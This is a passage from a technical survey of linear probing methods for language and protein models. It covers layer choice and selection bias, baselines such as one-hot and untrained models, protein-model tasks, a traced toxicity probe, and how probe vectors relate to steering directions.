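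Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared ways of reading two features in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Reading whether an answer was true from the last token gave an AUROC of 0.957 to 0.969, and mean pooling lowered it by 0.007 to 0.016. For the sentiment of a review, mean pooling raised the AUROC by 0.006 to 0.015 over the last token, but none of these gains was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

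Taking the highest score of any token was worse for both features, by up to 0.10. However, Sadeghi and Becker trained that probe on last tokens only and then applied it to every token. A probe trained on all tokens might have done better.

### The order of BERT's layers

Early work on layers suggested that language models process text in the order that linguists might expect. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, trained a series of probes on BERT, giving each probe access to one more layer than the last. If $\Delta_\ell$ is the improvement in score from adding layer $\ell$, their "expected layer" for a task is

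$$\bar E=\frac{\sum_{\ell\ge1}\ell\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell\ge1}\Delta_\ell}.$$

A task has a high expected layer if most of the improvement comes in later layers. Parts of speech had the lowest expected layer, followed by phrases, grammatical links between words, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing).

This order held on average, but not in every sentence. In a sentence about how a baseball player "smoked Toronto in the playoffs", probes on earlier layers labelled Toronto as a place. The label changed to an organisation, the team, only after the probes had identified Toronto as the thing being "smoked". Tenney and colleagues also found that most examples could be solved in the early layers, which they attributed to shallow shortcuts.

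Part of the order may come from the examples rather than the tasks. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, measured how far apart the relevant words were in each example. For examples of similar length, recognising names had a higher expected layer than finding grammatical links. But the order reversed when they compared names of three to five tokens with links spanning at least nine.

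Varying the mix of example lengths could produce 196 different rankings of seven tasks, which did not include part of speech, the task that came first in the earlier study. Seven tasks have 5,040 possible rankings, so the order was far from arbitrary, but comparing the layers of two features still requires examples of similar length.

### Are the middle layers best?

A language model's last layer prepares a prediction of the next token, which may make other features harder to read. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin et al., 2025) tested every layer of several models on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), such as classifying and clustering texts. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one, with average gains of 2% to 16%.

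The number of tasks in which an earlier layer beats the last is weaker evidence than it seems, because the last layer is compared with the best of many. If all 25 layers of a model were equally good, at least one of the other 24 would beat the last in 96% of tasks by chance. But chance doesn't explain the larger gains well, and the advantage over the last layer also appears in curves averaged over all 32 tasks.

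Skean and colleagues relate the pattern to how evenly a prompt's token vectors spread over directions. They measure this with the entropy $-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$, where $p_i$ is direction $i$'s share of the vectors' total squared length. In Pythia, the entropy dips in the middle layers, close to where task performance often peaks. BERT, which uses the text on both sides of each token, shows little dip. Four of the five image models they tested became steadily more accurate towards the last layer. The exception, AIM, peaked in the middle. It is trained to predict images one patch at a time, as a language model predicts tokens. They conclude that this kind of training causes the pattern, although AIM was the only image model that used it.

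In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (June 2026), Rizwan, Haider and colleagues found almost the opposite in the middle layers. They measured how well activations at each layer preserve the identity of their own token. Their probe transforms an activation $x$ into $Wx+b$, compares the result with the model's input vector for every token in the vocabulary, and favours the most similar. The probe's accuracy was high in the earliest layers and lowest around the middle, then partly recovered before falling again near the end. If models gradually replaced words with meanings, accuracy would fall steadily with depth.

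The middle layers did not make up for this with better representations of meaning. On MTEB's classification, retrieval and text-similarity tasks, performance improved at first, then dipped or stalled at about 40–60% of the model's depth before improving again. The best layer was usually among the last few, though not always the final one. Clustering mostly improved with depth, and reranking hardly changed.

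Rizwan and colleagues also compared sentences such as "Justin Fleming was originally from" with a paraphrase ("Justin Fleming was native to") and a misleading alternative ("Andrew Durante is originally from"). A layer passed if its vectors for the first two were closer to each other than either was to the third. Failures were most common around the middle layers. Separation improved in later layers, but on a harder dataset many failures remained in the upper layers.

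Some of the apparent loss of token identity may come from the probe. For activations with 4,096 dimensions, $W$ has almost 17 million weights, while the training set had about 150,000 tokens. Low entropy also means that a few directions dominate the activations, which can make a regularised probe miss weaker features. Neither problem would explain the failed comparisons between sentences, which used no trained probe.

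The two studies tested mostly different models, and neither supports a general rule about the middle layers. Both found that the last layer is often not the best. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail? (2026)* found the same for probes that detect social bias in GPT-2 Small and BERT, but the best layer was the first or second in five of eight cases. The evidence of bias was mostly in particular words, which early layers preserve well.

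### Separability that appears and fades

The best layer can also change while a model writes. Chun and colleagues mapped these changes across layers and tokens using nested true-or-false expressions, and measured separability without a trained probe. In Ministral 3 8B Reasoning, the answer to a step first became more separable in layers 13 to 15, as the model began working on that step. The increase then spread to all layers at the token just before the written result. Afterwards, separability fell quickly in the middle layers but remained higher in the early ones.

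When the model later needed the result for another step, separability rose again, though less than before. To check whether this second rise was only preparation for writing the result again, Chun and colleagues had the model hide its intermediate logic behind asterisks. The rise still occurred. They found a similar pattern when the model judged applicants' eligibility from short written descriptions.

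Trained probes stayed accurate after separability fell. Chun and colleagues interpret this as a difference between information the model retains and information that is ready for use. The timing fits that interpretation but does not show that a drop in separability stops later layers from using the result. Comparing layers with a single curve averaged over all tokens would hide most of these changes.

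### The best of 41 layers

Suppose a researcher probes a 40-layer model, including layer 0, for a feature with three equally common classes. With 750 test examples and no real signal, each layer's accuracy is 33.3% on average, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\frac13\cdot\frac23}{750}}\approx1.7\text{ percentage points}.$$

The best of 41 independent scores is on average about 2.17 standard errors above the mean, so the researcher would expect the best layer to score about 37% even though no layer contains anything useful. A layer chosen in advance would score 37% or more by chance in about one experiment in 60, but at least one of 41 independent layers would do so in about half of experiments. With only 100 test examples, the expected best score would be about 44%.

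Choosing the best of real layers inflates the result less because neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their probes tend to make the same mistakes. If the chance errors of every pair of layers have correlation $r$, the expected inflation is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-r}$. With $r=0.9$, the best layer would average about 34.5% instead of 37%. Trying several token positions, kinds of pooling and penalties adds more chances to get a high score by luck.

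The size of this bias varies widely. In Acharya and colleagues' study, reporting the peak would have raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models (2026)* probed models of brain recordings and found that choosing the layer on test data raised the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer appeared to beat the model's output only because the layer was chosen on test data. In 11 others, the advantage was real, but the largest of these advantages also appeared in a copy of the model with random weights, so pretraining had not produced it.

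### Choosing on separate data

The remedy is to choose the layer the same way as the penalty $\lambda$. The researcher trains a probe at every layer, selects one using validation data, and evaluates only that probe on the test set. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, for example, selects the earliest layer with the highest AUROC in cross-validation within the training set.

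With few examples, *nested cross-validation* makes better use of the data. An outer loop holds back a test portion, and an inner loop chooses the layer using the rest. Repeating this with different test portions can select a different layer each time, so the final score describes the whole procedure rather than any one layer. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation (2026)* used this method with 444 programming tasks and 50 random splits. The inner loop chose layer 30 most often, but in only 16 of the splits, and it chose layer 29 in 13, so saying that the feature "is at layer 30" would be much too precise.

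Choosing a layer on separate validation data removes the selection bias, but the chosen layer may still work poorly on other kinds of text. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors (2026)*, ordinary validation chose layers 4 and 5 of Llama 3.3 70B for two probes, which then separated lies from honest answers weakly or barely at all on most tests. Probes on later layers scored much higher on some tests but lower on others. If a probe has to work on unfamiliar data, the validation set should come from a source not used in the training or test set.

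The researcher should publish the curve of probe scores across all layers, with error bars and the same curve for an untrained copy of the model. The curve shows whether the chosen layer stands out or lies on a plateau. To estimate the chance level for the peak, the researcher can shuffle the labels, repeat the entire sweep many times, and record the best score from each sweep. These best scores account for both the number of layers and the correlations between them.

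### Why a peak does not locate use

Each layer adds to the activation it receives, so a probe can still read a feature many layers after the model has used it. Later layers can also make the feature easier to read by removing others that interfere with it. The layer where a linear probe is most accurate may come before or after the layers that use the feature.

Sadeghi and Becker compared probing with steering at ten layers of Llama-3.1-8B. They steered the model by adding the difference of class means, scaled to a tenth of the activation's length. The table gives the best probe's AUROC and the steering effect at five of these layers. For truth, the effect is the change in the model's preference for true answers over false ones. For sentiment, it is the change in its preference for positive words over negative ones. The two effects are on different scales.

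| Layer | Truth, probe | Truth, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.886 | −0.016 | 0.915 | 0.071 |
| 10 | 0.946 | 0.455 | 0.971 | 0.300 |
| 14 | 0.960 | 0.333 | 0.980 | 0.849 |
| 20 | 0.948 | 0.065 | 0.970 | 1.097 |
| 28 | 0.937 | 0.011 | 0.964 | 1.135 |

Neither probe curve would have predicted where steering worked. The two curves have nearly the same shape, with a peak at layer 14 and little decline afterwards. Steering towards truth worked best at layer 10 and had almost no effect by layer 28, although a probe could still read the feature there with an AUROC of 0.937. Steering at layer 28 changed the model's predictions on unrelated text more than steering at layer 4 did, so a weaker disturbance does not explain the loss of effect. Steering towards sentiment remained effective to the end, perhaps because a vector added near the output can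 directly raise the probability of positive words.

Wang and colleagues found a related mismatch during training. Their probes usually became more accurate as training went on. They also measured how sensitive the model's next-token loss was to the directions the probe read, relative to a control task. For part of speech in the third layer of Pythia-1B, this sensitivity peaked early and then fell.

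## Testing whether low-level features explain the score

Even at a well-chosen layer, most of a probe's score can come from something simple, such as which words the text contains. To check for this, researchers compare the probe with baselines that each lack part of what a trained model provides. If a baseline scores nearly the same as the probe, the probe's score probably does not depend on the part that baseline lacks.

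### Three meanings of "early"

Researchers call such features "low-level", "shallow" or "early", often as if the words were interchangeable. They can mean three different things:

- **A simple property of the input.** Whether a review contains the word "terrible" is a *low-level feature*, because anyone can check it without understanding the review.
- **A shallow layer.** A probe can read the feature after only a few of the model's layers.
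- **An early point in training.** The model already represented the feature after a small part of its training.

Many features fit all three descriptions, but there are exceptions. The presence of the word "terrible" is a simple property, but a probe on a later token may detect it only in deeper layers. A feature readable at layer 3 may be complex, since three layers can combine information from many tokens. And a model may learn only late in training that some rare word is an insult, although checking whether a word is on a list of insults is simple.

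### The baselines

| Baseline | What it removes | What an equally good score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts or one-hot input | The whole model | Simple properties of the input are enough |
| Layer 0 | All context | Individual tokens are enough |
| Untrained copy of the model | Everything the model learned | The architecture is enough |
| Trained weights in shuffled order | The arrangement of the learned weights | Only the sizes of the weights matter |
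| Shallower layer | Later computation | Later layers make the feature no easier to read |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later training | Further training does not help |
| Smaller model | Extra parameters | Greater size does not help |

A *one-hot* encoding represents each token as a vector with one entry for every possible token. The entry for the token that occurs is 1 and the rest are 0. Averaging these vectors over a text gives a vector whose entry for token $v$ is $c_v$, the fraction of the text's tokens that are $v$.

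The layer-0 baseline is closely related. Let $E$ be the table of the model's input vectors, with one row per token. If the probe averages layer-0 activations over the text, its score is

$$w\cdot(E^{\top}c)=(Ew)\cdot c,$$

plus a constant if the model adds position vectors and all texts have the same length. The probe is therefore a word-count classifier whose weights must have the form $Ew$. The smallest Llama 2 model has 32,000 possible tokens and 4,096 dimensions, so a layer-0 probe has fewer free weights than a classifier on word counts. This baseline is useless on a template's last token, which is always the same.

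An untrained copy of the model can do better than either of these, because even random layers pass information between positions. The DINOv3 experiments showed that the penalty for a probe on the untrained copy has to be chosen separately.

A probe and a baseline can have equal scores but use different information, so comparing them on the baseline's mistakes is more informative than comparing their average scores. Suppose a word-count classifier and a probe both classify 900 of 1,000 texts correctly. If the probe detects the same words, it will fail on most of the 100 texts that the classifier got wrong. If its mistakes are independent of the classifier's, it will get about 90 of those 100 right.

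### Ten tasks for protein models

The most systematic use of these baselines comes from biology. Proteins are chains of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds. A protein language model treats each amino acid as a token and learns by filling in tokens that its developers have hidden. Li, Amini and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Reuse and Scaling*, ran 370 experiments to find out why the activations of such models help to predict what proteins do. (This is a different Li from the one in the Othello study.)

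They used two families of models: ESM, which are transformers, and CARP, which are convolutional networks. The largest ESM model in their layer-by-layer tests has 33 layers and 650 million parameters, and the largest CARP model has 56 layers and 640 million. At each layer they trained a linear classifier or a ridge regression on ten tasks:

- **Secondary structure** (three tasks): whether each amino acid belongs to a helix, a strand or a loose coil. The tasks share one training set and have different test sets.
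- **Cell location:** which of ten parts of a cell a protein belongs in.
- **Melting temperature:** how much heat a protein tolerates.
- **GB1** (three tasks): how well mutants of one small protein domain bind to antibodies.
- **AAV** (two tasks): how well mutants of a virus used in gene therapy function.

For secondary structure, the probe read each amino acid's own activation. For everything else, it read the average over the whole protein.

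The table gives scores for the last layer of the largest ESM model. The scores are accuracies for secondary structure and cell location, and rank correlations between predicted and measured values for the other tasks. "Two to many" means the researchers trained the probe on proteins with one or two mutations and tested it on proteins with more.

| Task | One-hot | Untrained | Shuffled weights | Trained |
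|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary structure (CB513 test set) | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| Cell location | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Melting temperature | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| AAV, two to many | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| GB1, low to high binding | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| GB1, random split | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| AAV, one to many | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| GB1, two to rest | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.54 |

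On the random GB1 split, the trained model scores 0.88, while the one-hot encoding, which uses no language model, scores 0.79. Comparing the trained model only with chance would therefore have been misleading.

Li and colleagues sorted the tasks into three groups. On the three secondary-structure tasks, the pretrained models beat every baseline and kept improving with depth, model size and further training. On five other tasks (cell location, melting temperature, AAV two to many, and two GB1 tasks), the models also beat the baselines but did not keep improving with depth or training. Most of the gain on these five came in the first three to five layers. Li and colleagues suggest that these tasks rely on "low-level features learned early in pretraining". On the last two tasks in the table, they found no benefit from pretraining beyond what the baselines could explain.

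The evidence for the last group is mixed. The larger CARP models beat their untrained and shuffled copies on the AAV one-to-many task. The 640-million-parameter model scored 0.43, against 0.21 untrained and 0.26 shuffled, and both differences pass the researchers' significance test. On the GB1 two-to-rest task, the same model scored 0.58, only slightly above the 0.54 for one-hot encoding. That task had only 381 training examples for 1,280-dimensional activations, so a poorly estimated probe could have hidden a real benefit.

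### What counts as improving

For the comparison with untrained and shuffled models, Li and colleagues used three random seeds and required a one-tailed $p$-value below 0.05. For depth, they calculated the rank correlation between layer number and task score and required it to exceed 0.9. They did the same for pretraining, using the model's loss on its own training task at different checkpoints. Only CARP had public checkpoints.

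| Task | Depth, CARP | Depth, ESM | Pretraining, CARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary structure, three test sets | 0.985 to 0.991 | 0.953 to 0.957 | 0.949 to 1.000 |
| Cell location | 0.694 | 0.621 | 0.832 |
| Melting temperature | −0.090 | −0.432 | 0.552 |
| AAV, two to many | 0.809 | 0.014 | 0.483 |
| GB1, low to high binding | 0.289 | 0.814 | −0.392 |
| GB1, random split | 0.325 | 0.850 | 0.441 |
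| AAV, one to many | 0.853 | 0.757 | 0.727 |
| GB1, two to rest | 0.436 | −0.267 | −0.084 |

The researchers call their thresholds arbitrary, and they could not estimate error bars without retraining several large models from scratch. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 would not change the grouping, because only secondary structure exceeds 0.8 in all three columns. Cell location is a borderline case, since at 0.6 it would also count as improving with both depth and pretraining.

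A rank correlation also measures how consistently a curve rises, not where it peaks. Suppose a task improves steadily up to layer 27 of 33, then falls steadily over the last six layers to just above its level at layer 15. Its correlation is about 0.87, so it fails the test, although its best layer is deep in the network. Conversely, a task that makes nearly all its improvement in five layers and then creeps upward has a correlation of 1.

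The pretraining column also makes it hard to separate the effect of further training from that of model size. The reported $p$-values correspond to 12 checkpoints, which fits four from each of the three larger CARP models. Every checkpoint of a larger model had a lower loss than every checkpoint of a smaller one, so ordering the checkpoints by loss orders them mainly by size. A task that improved with size but gained nothing from further training would have an expected correlation of 0.895, almost enough to pass. The perfect correlation on two of the secondary-structure test sets is convincing, because it requires improvement from each checkpoint to the next within each size. But the correlation of 0.832 for cell location could come from size alone.

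Three of the five plateauing tasks (cell location, melting temperature and AAV two to many) improved with model size. Li and colleagues suspected that extra parameters were partly responsible, since untrained ESM models also improved with size on two tasks. But extra parameters explain little of the improvement on melting temperature, where the trained models rose from 0.48 to 0.58 as they grew from 43 to 670 million parameters, while the untrained ones rose only from 0.36 to 0.38.

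### Is the plateau in the model or in the readout?

Li and colleagues acknowledge that a plateau may reflect how the probe reads the activations rather than what the model has computed. They used linear probes on frozen models, and cite earlier work in which fine-tuning the whole model did better on many tasks and averaging over the protein was rarely the best choice.

They also write that their scores on the five plateauing tasks were typically below those of fully fine-tuned models, so the tasks had not reached a ceiling. Their results table only partly supports this. It includes fine-tuned scores for three of the five tasks, with one CARP and one ESM model for each. Fine-tuning was clearly better in two of these six comparisons, raising CARP's score on the AAV two-to-many task from 0.68 to 0.81 and ESM's on melting temperature from 0.58 to 0.67. It was ahead by 0.01 in a third comparison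 and worse in the other three.

If fine-tuning clearly beats the linear probe, the labels are predictable beyond the plateau. But the probe may not have missed anything in the frozen activations, because fine-tuning uses the task's labels to change the model's weights and can create a feature that was not there before.

Averaging could matter more than linearity. By the earlier formula, an averaged layer-0 activation depends only on how much of each amino acid a protein contains, so two mutants with the same substitution at different positions have identical averages. The first few layers mix information about position and neighbours into each activation, so the averages can then differ. Part of the steep early gain therefore comes from the averaging, whatever the task.

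Li and colleagues also tried learned attention pooling followed by a small perceptron. On the last layer, it did worse than the linear probe on almost every task. For melting temperature with the largest CARP model, it scored 0.49 and the linear probe scored 0.58. The more flexible readout probably did worse because it had too little data or was poorly trained, so this test does not rule out a better readout.

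The difference between secondary structure and other tasks also appears with nonlinear probes in other models, which makes linearity a less likely explanation for it. Hart, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Protein Language Models Diverge from Natural Language*, attached perceptrons with one hidden layer to every layer of three protein models. Middle layers beat the last one by up to several percentage points when predicting a protein's location, its biological role or the reaction it catalyses, but they found no such advantage for secondary structure.

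### Shallow layers without simple features

Li and colleagues' secondary structure task differed from their other tasks in two ways. It concerned a protein's structure, and it was the only task in which the probe read single amino acids. Their design can't separate the effects of these two differences.

*Task- and dataset-specific information in protein language models* (Joeres, Senatorov and colleagues, 2026) covered more combinations, with 13 models and 15 tasks. Probes that predicted which amino acids bind small molecules, a functional property, mostly improved with depth, as did probes for secondary structure. For recognising a whole protein's fold, the best layer came early enough that cutting the model off there made it up to twice as fast. The best depth apparently depended on whether the task concerned single amino acids, like the models' own training task, rather than on whether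 it concerned function or structure.

To test this explanation, the researchers fine-tuned a 150-million-parameter ESM-2 model on six tasks and probed every layer again. The original model's scores on whole-protein tasks had peaked before the last layer. After fine-tuning, they generally rose through the last layer, while the layers became worse at predicting hidden amino acids. So scores can peak early even on a complicated task, because the later layers specialise in something else.

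Joeres and colleagues compared two tasks on the same proteins: deciding whether a protein sits in a membrane, and choosing among ten locations in the cell. The second task is much harder, but the curves of score against layer had an average correlation of 0.98. If the best layer reflected a task's complexity, the harder task should peak later. The curves for melting temperature and for a protein's source species were also similar, with a correlation of 0.85. Species from hot environments tend to have heat-resistant proteins, so a probe for melting temperature may partly be detecting the species.

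They also found the last layer best in only 21% of 186 combinations of model and task. This matters for Li and colleagues' comparison of model sizes, which used only last layers. At the best layer, the correlation for melting temperature rose from 0.61 in the smallest ESM-2 model to 0.79 in one with 3 billion parameters, and the score for the ten locations rose from 0.44 to 0.62. Choosing the best layer on the same data slightly favours deeper models, but probably not enough to explain these increases.

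### Does making the model bigger help?

*Medium-sized protein language models perform well at transfer learning on realistic datasets* (Vieira, Handojo and Wilke, 2025) tested models with 8 million to 15 billion parameters. Larger models usually did better, but the gains were small beyond several hundred million parameters. On mutation data, an ESM-2 model with 150 million parameters did slightly better than one with 3 billion.

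Fine-tuning five sizes of ESM-2 on 31 of the mutation datasets gave higher scores than reading frozen activations, but the improvement again levelled off at around 650 million parameters. A linear readout alone therefore can't explain the plateau.

A shortage of labels could also cause the plateau, even if larger models represented more useful features. When the researchers varied the amount of data, the 15-billion-parameter model began to overtake the smaller ones only once its regression could use more dimensions. They conclude that taking full advantage of the largest models requires at least about 10,000 examples.

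Their results by layer contradict the idea of early saturation. They probed all 30 layers of ESM C 300M, a newer protein model, on 40 mutation datasets. The last layer was most often the best, usually followed by the one before it. In contrast, Joeres and colleagues found that shallow layers were best for much of their mutation data. The two groups used different datasets and fitted their regressions differently, and the difference between their results remains unexplained.

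Larger models can also do worse for reasons unrelated to probes. *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied predictions based on the probability a model assigns to each mutant. Larger models tend to assign the natural protein a higher probability. When that probability becomes extreme, nearly all mutations get similar scores, and the model can no longer rank them. Such a decline is little evidence of which features a probe could read.

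Performance often fails to improve with scale outside biology too. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (2025) cites a meta-analysis by Lourie and colleagues in which only 39% of 46 tasks improved predictably as models grew. Attributing every such failure to low-level features would be a mistake.

### A probe that kept improving

In *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (June 2026), Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues reported a whole-protein task on which larger models did help. Using 10,400 proteins, they trained logistic regressions to distinguish proteins of human viruses from those of cellular organisms. They grouped similar proteins and assigned each group entirely to training, validation or test, to keep close relatives of the training proteins out of the test set.

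The researchers compared the probes with logistic regressions on three simple features of a protein: its length, its amino-acid composition, and its counts of the 400 possible pairs of neighbouring amino acids. The probes beat the best of these regressions at every model size, and their AUROC reached 0.97 or more with larger models. The probes also beat a classifier that used only how well the language model could reconstruct each protein. When the researchers left out one family of viruses at a time, the average AUROC on the missing family was above 0.96.

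AUROC hid most of the benefit of scale when scores were near the top of its range. At a threshold where only one cellular protein in 1,000 is misclassified as viral, the probe on the smallest ESM-2 model detected 6% of viral proteins, and the probe on the largest detected 55%. For the newer ESM C models, the detection rate rose from 48% to 83%. A score can therefore seem to have stopped improving just because the metric has little room left to rise.

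The comparison is good evidence that the probes use more than length, composition and neighbouring pairs, but they may still rely on longer patterns that a simple classifier could also count. Bigot and colleagues used only last-layer activations from fully trained models, so their result does not show how much of the signal was present in shallow layers, earlier checkpoints or untrained copies.

### Two features behind a toxicity probe

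None of the experiments on proteins identified the individual features that a probe used. Palit, Draye and colleagues tried to do this for text in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (August 2026). They trained probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truth on Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with 26 layers. They computed each probe vector as the difference between the class means at the last token, using 5,000 examples per class.

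They then traced each probe's score back through the model:

1. They replaced part of every layer with a *transcoder*, a network that approximates that part's output as a sum of a few learned features. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it imitates a computation instead of rebuilding an activation.
2. For each of 100 prompts, they calculated how much every active feature contributed to the probe's score and kept the main contributors.
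3. They used ridge regression to predict how far each prompt's score lay from the probe's decision threshold, given only which features were present.

For toxicity, two first-layer features accounted for most of the signal. Palit and colleagues describe one as active on insults about a person's intelligence and the other as active on expletives and slurs. Each appeared in about half the prompts. When either was present, the predicted score moved by more than 17 points, enough to change its sign. The rank correlation between the predictions and the probe's actual scores was at least 0.66 at every layer and reached 0.86.

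This result is unsurprising given the training data, which paired toxic sentences with polite rewrites on the same topic. Because both versions share their topical words, the researchers expected the pairing to force the probe to detect an intent to harm. But a polite rewrite usually removes the insults, so the two versions differ in their offensive words.

One of the two descriptions is doubtful, however. The supposed slur feature also appeared in 87 of 100 film-review prompts, both positive and negative, where the researchers describe it as a marker of film reviews. Few film reviews contain slurs, so the feature probably responds to something broader. The regression is also correlational and had as many candidate features as prompts. In a separate test, Palit and colleagues removed about 190 features that contributed to the toxicity score but not to the model's next word. The average score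 fell from 102.5 to 41.3, and the next word never changed. They did not report removing only the two first-layer features, which would have tested the claim directly.

The other probes had no such simple explanation:

| Probe | Accuracy at traced layer | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 90.0% (layer 22) | Two first-layer features predict much of the score |
| Sentiment | 80.1% (layer 21) | The most informative feature marks film reviews, whether positive or negative |
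| Reasoning | 87.6% (layer 15) | One feature marks comparisons such as "formal or casual" |
| Truth | 88.2% (layer 14) | Most informative features are in the middle layers and appear in few prompts |

For sentiment, the features explained at most 23% of the variation in the probe's score, and only 8% at layer 21. One feature from layer 6 responded to superlatives and other words of praise, even when those words were part of names. The researchers suggest that sentiment depends on negation, metaphor and the sentence as a whole. That is plausible, but the method could also have missed simpler causes, because it recorded only whether a feature was present, not how strong it was.

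The truth probe's most informative features included one for place names and another for statements in the style of news reports. Palit and colleagues interpret the place-name feature as a detector of falsehoods such as "The capital of France is Berlin". The true version of that sentence also contains place names, so detecting them would not be enough to tell the two versions apart. The reasoning result looks more like a confound, because all the reasoning questions came from one benchmark and all the factual ones from another. The feature for comparisons appeared in 71 reasoning prompts and no factual ones.

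### How often are low-level features enough?

Li and colleagues conclude that performance on most of their tasks relies on low-level features. Five of the ten tasks fit the pattern they describe, in which pretraining helps but the benefit soon levels off. The ten tasks are not independent, since they come from only five datasets. Four of those datasets contributed at least one task that fits the pattern.

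For properties of whole proteins, there is good evidence that later layers often add little to what a probe can read from an averaged activation. It is much less clear that the useful features are simple. The largest trained models beat the one-hot encoding on all five tasks, so simple properties of the input did not account for the whole score. On melting temperature, the largest ESM model scored 0.58, compared with 0.12 for the one-hot encoding and 0.32 for an untrained copy. The features useful for that task are "low-level" only in the sense that early layers already contain much of what the probe needs.

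For text, there is more direct evidence that simple properties of the input can account for much of a score. In the earlier examples, these properties were spelling when predicting the locations of places, simple length measurements for learners' essays, and word frequencies for reasoning problems. Researchers chose many of these cases because they already suspected a shortcut, so the examples can't show how common the problem is among probes in general. A word-count baseline is still worth running every time, especially when the two classes come from different sources or differ in characteristic words.

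When a baseline that uses only low-level features does well, the most useful test examples are the ones it gets wrong. For a toxicity probe, these could include politely worded threats and harmless reports that quote a slur.

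## Testing whether the probe's direction is isolated and used

A toxicity probe that beats a word-count classifier and recognises polite threats must be using more than offensive words. Its direction may still mix toxicity with other features, and the model may not use that direction when it generates text. Some tests for these problems need only saved activations and labels, so it makes sense to run them before changing anything inside the model.

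### From the probe vector to the feature's direction

A probe vector $w$ can differ from the direction in which the feature moves the activations. Haufe and colleagues prove that the direction belonging to a single probe is

$$a\;\propto\;\Sigma_x w=\mathrm{Cov}(x,\;w\cdot x),$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of the activations. In practice, this means calculating the covariance between each entry of the activation and the probe's score.

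In one of their examples, only the first of two channels differs on average between the classes, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to $(1,2)$, which the formula converts to $(1,0)$.

The formula assumes that everything else in the activations is uncorrelated with the probe's score, which is false for confounded data. Take the cat texts again, with 90% of them happy and 10% of the other texts happy. The vector $(1,-1)$ still reads "cat" perfectly, but $\Sigma_x w$ points along $(1.8,\,0.8)$, the difference of class means, which includes happiness. One solution is to calculate the covariance on balanced data. Another is to probe for both features and use the general version of the formula,

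$$A=\Sigma_x W\Sigma_s^{-1},$$

where the columns of $W$ are the probe vectors and $\Sigma_s$ is the covariance of their scores. With $(1,-1)$ for "cat" and $(0,1)$ for "happy", this gives the correct directions, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, even on the confounded data. No version of the formula can repair a probe that reads the wrong thing.

Schouten and Bloem (2025) point out in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* that a classifier's weights are perpendicular to the boundary between the classes, whereas steering needs the direction an activation must move in to change the feature. Yet researchers often steer with a probe's raw weights.

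Sadeghi and Becker measured what this costs. They tested a series of directions

$$w_\lambda\;\propto\;(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the difference of class means and $\Sigma$ the covariance within classes. A small $\lambda$ gives a probe that cancels other features, and a very large one gives $\theta$ itself. They compared the directions at strengths that changed the model's next-token predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

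In all three models, the best probes for truth and sentiment had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for $\theta$. The best steering directions lay closer to $\theta$. For truth, the best probe vector had 21 to 64% of the steering effect of $\theta$. For sentiment, it steered about as well as $\theta$, and a direction between the two steered 27 to 56% better. This advantage is doubtful because it disappeared in two models and shrank in the third when the researchers used matching texts for probing and steering.

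### Checking the score against other labelled features

A probe's score should not change with features that it is meant to ignore. If a set of texts has labels for several features, an ordinary regression can predict the score from all of them:

$$w\cdot x\approx\beta_0+\sum_j\beta_j z_j.$$

In a linear representation, $\beta_j$ estimates $w\cdot a_j$, which is how much feature $j$ moves the score. An isolated probe has a large coefficient for its own feature and coefficients near zero for the rest. The regression can separate the features only if their values differ in some of the texts.

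For two yes-or-no features, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, propose a simpler measure. They test the probe only on examples that break the usual correlation, such as unhappy cat texts and happy texts about something else. They compare its accuracy with that of a "clean" probe, trained on examples that all have the same value of the correlated feature. The *spuriousness score* is

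$$\psi=\left|\,1-\frac{\text{accuracy of the probe}}{\text{accuracy of the clean probe}}\,\right|.$$

A score of 0 means the two probes do equally well on these examples. The penalised cat probe that had become a happiness detector was 90% accurate overall but wrong on every example of this kind, so its score is 1. Kumar and colleagues could also change the correlated feature directly in artificial texts, and the spuriousness score had a correlation of 0.83 with the resulting change in a classifier's output.

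They also prove that a probe may use a correlated feature even when the target feature alone is enough to classify every example. Suppose the first entry of an activation carries the target and the second carries a confound. Half of the positive examples are at $(1,1)$ and half at $(3,-1)$, and the negative examples are at $(-1,-1)$ and $(-3,1)$. A probe that uses only the first entry classifies every example correctly, and the closest examples are 1 from its boundary. A probe with direction $(1,1)$ also classifies them all correctly, but every example is $\sqrt2$ from its boundary. Logistic regression with a vanishing penalty converges to the direction with the wider margin, so it gives the confound as much weight as the target. It would then misclassify a new positive example at $(1,-2)$.

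Neither measure can detect a confound that nobody has labelled.

### Removing the directions that probes find

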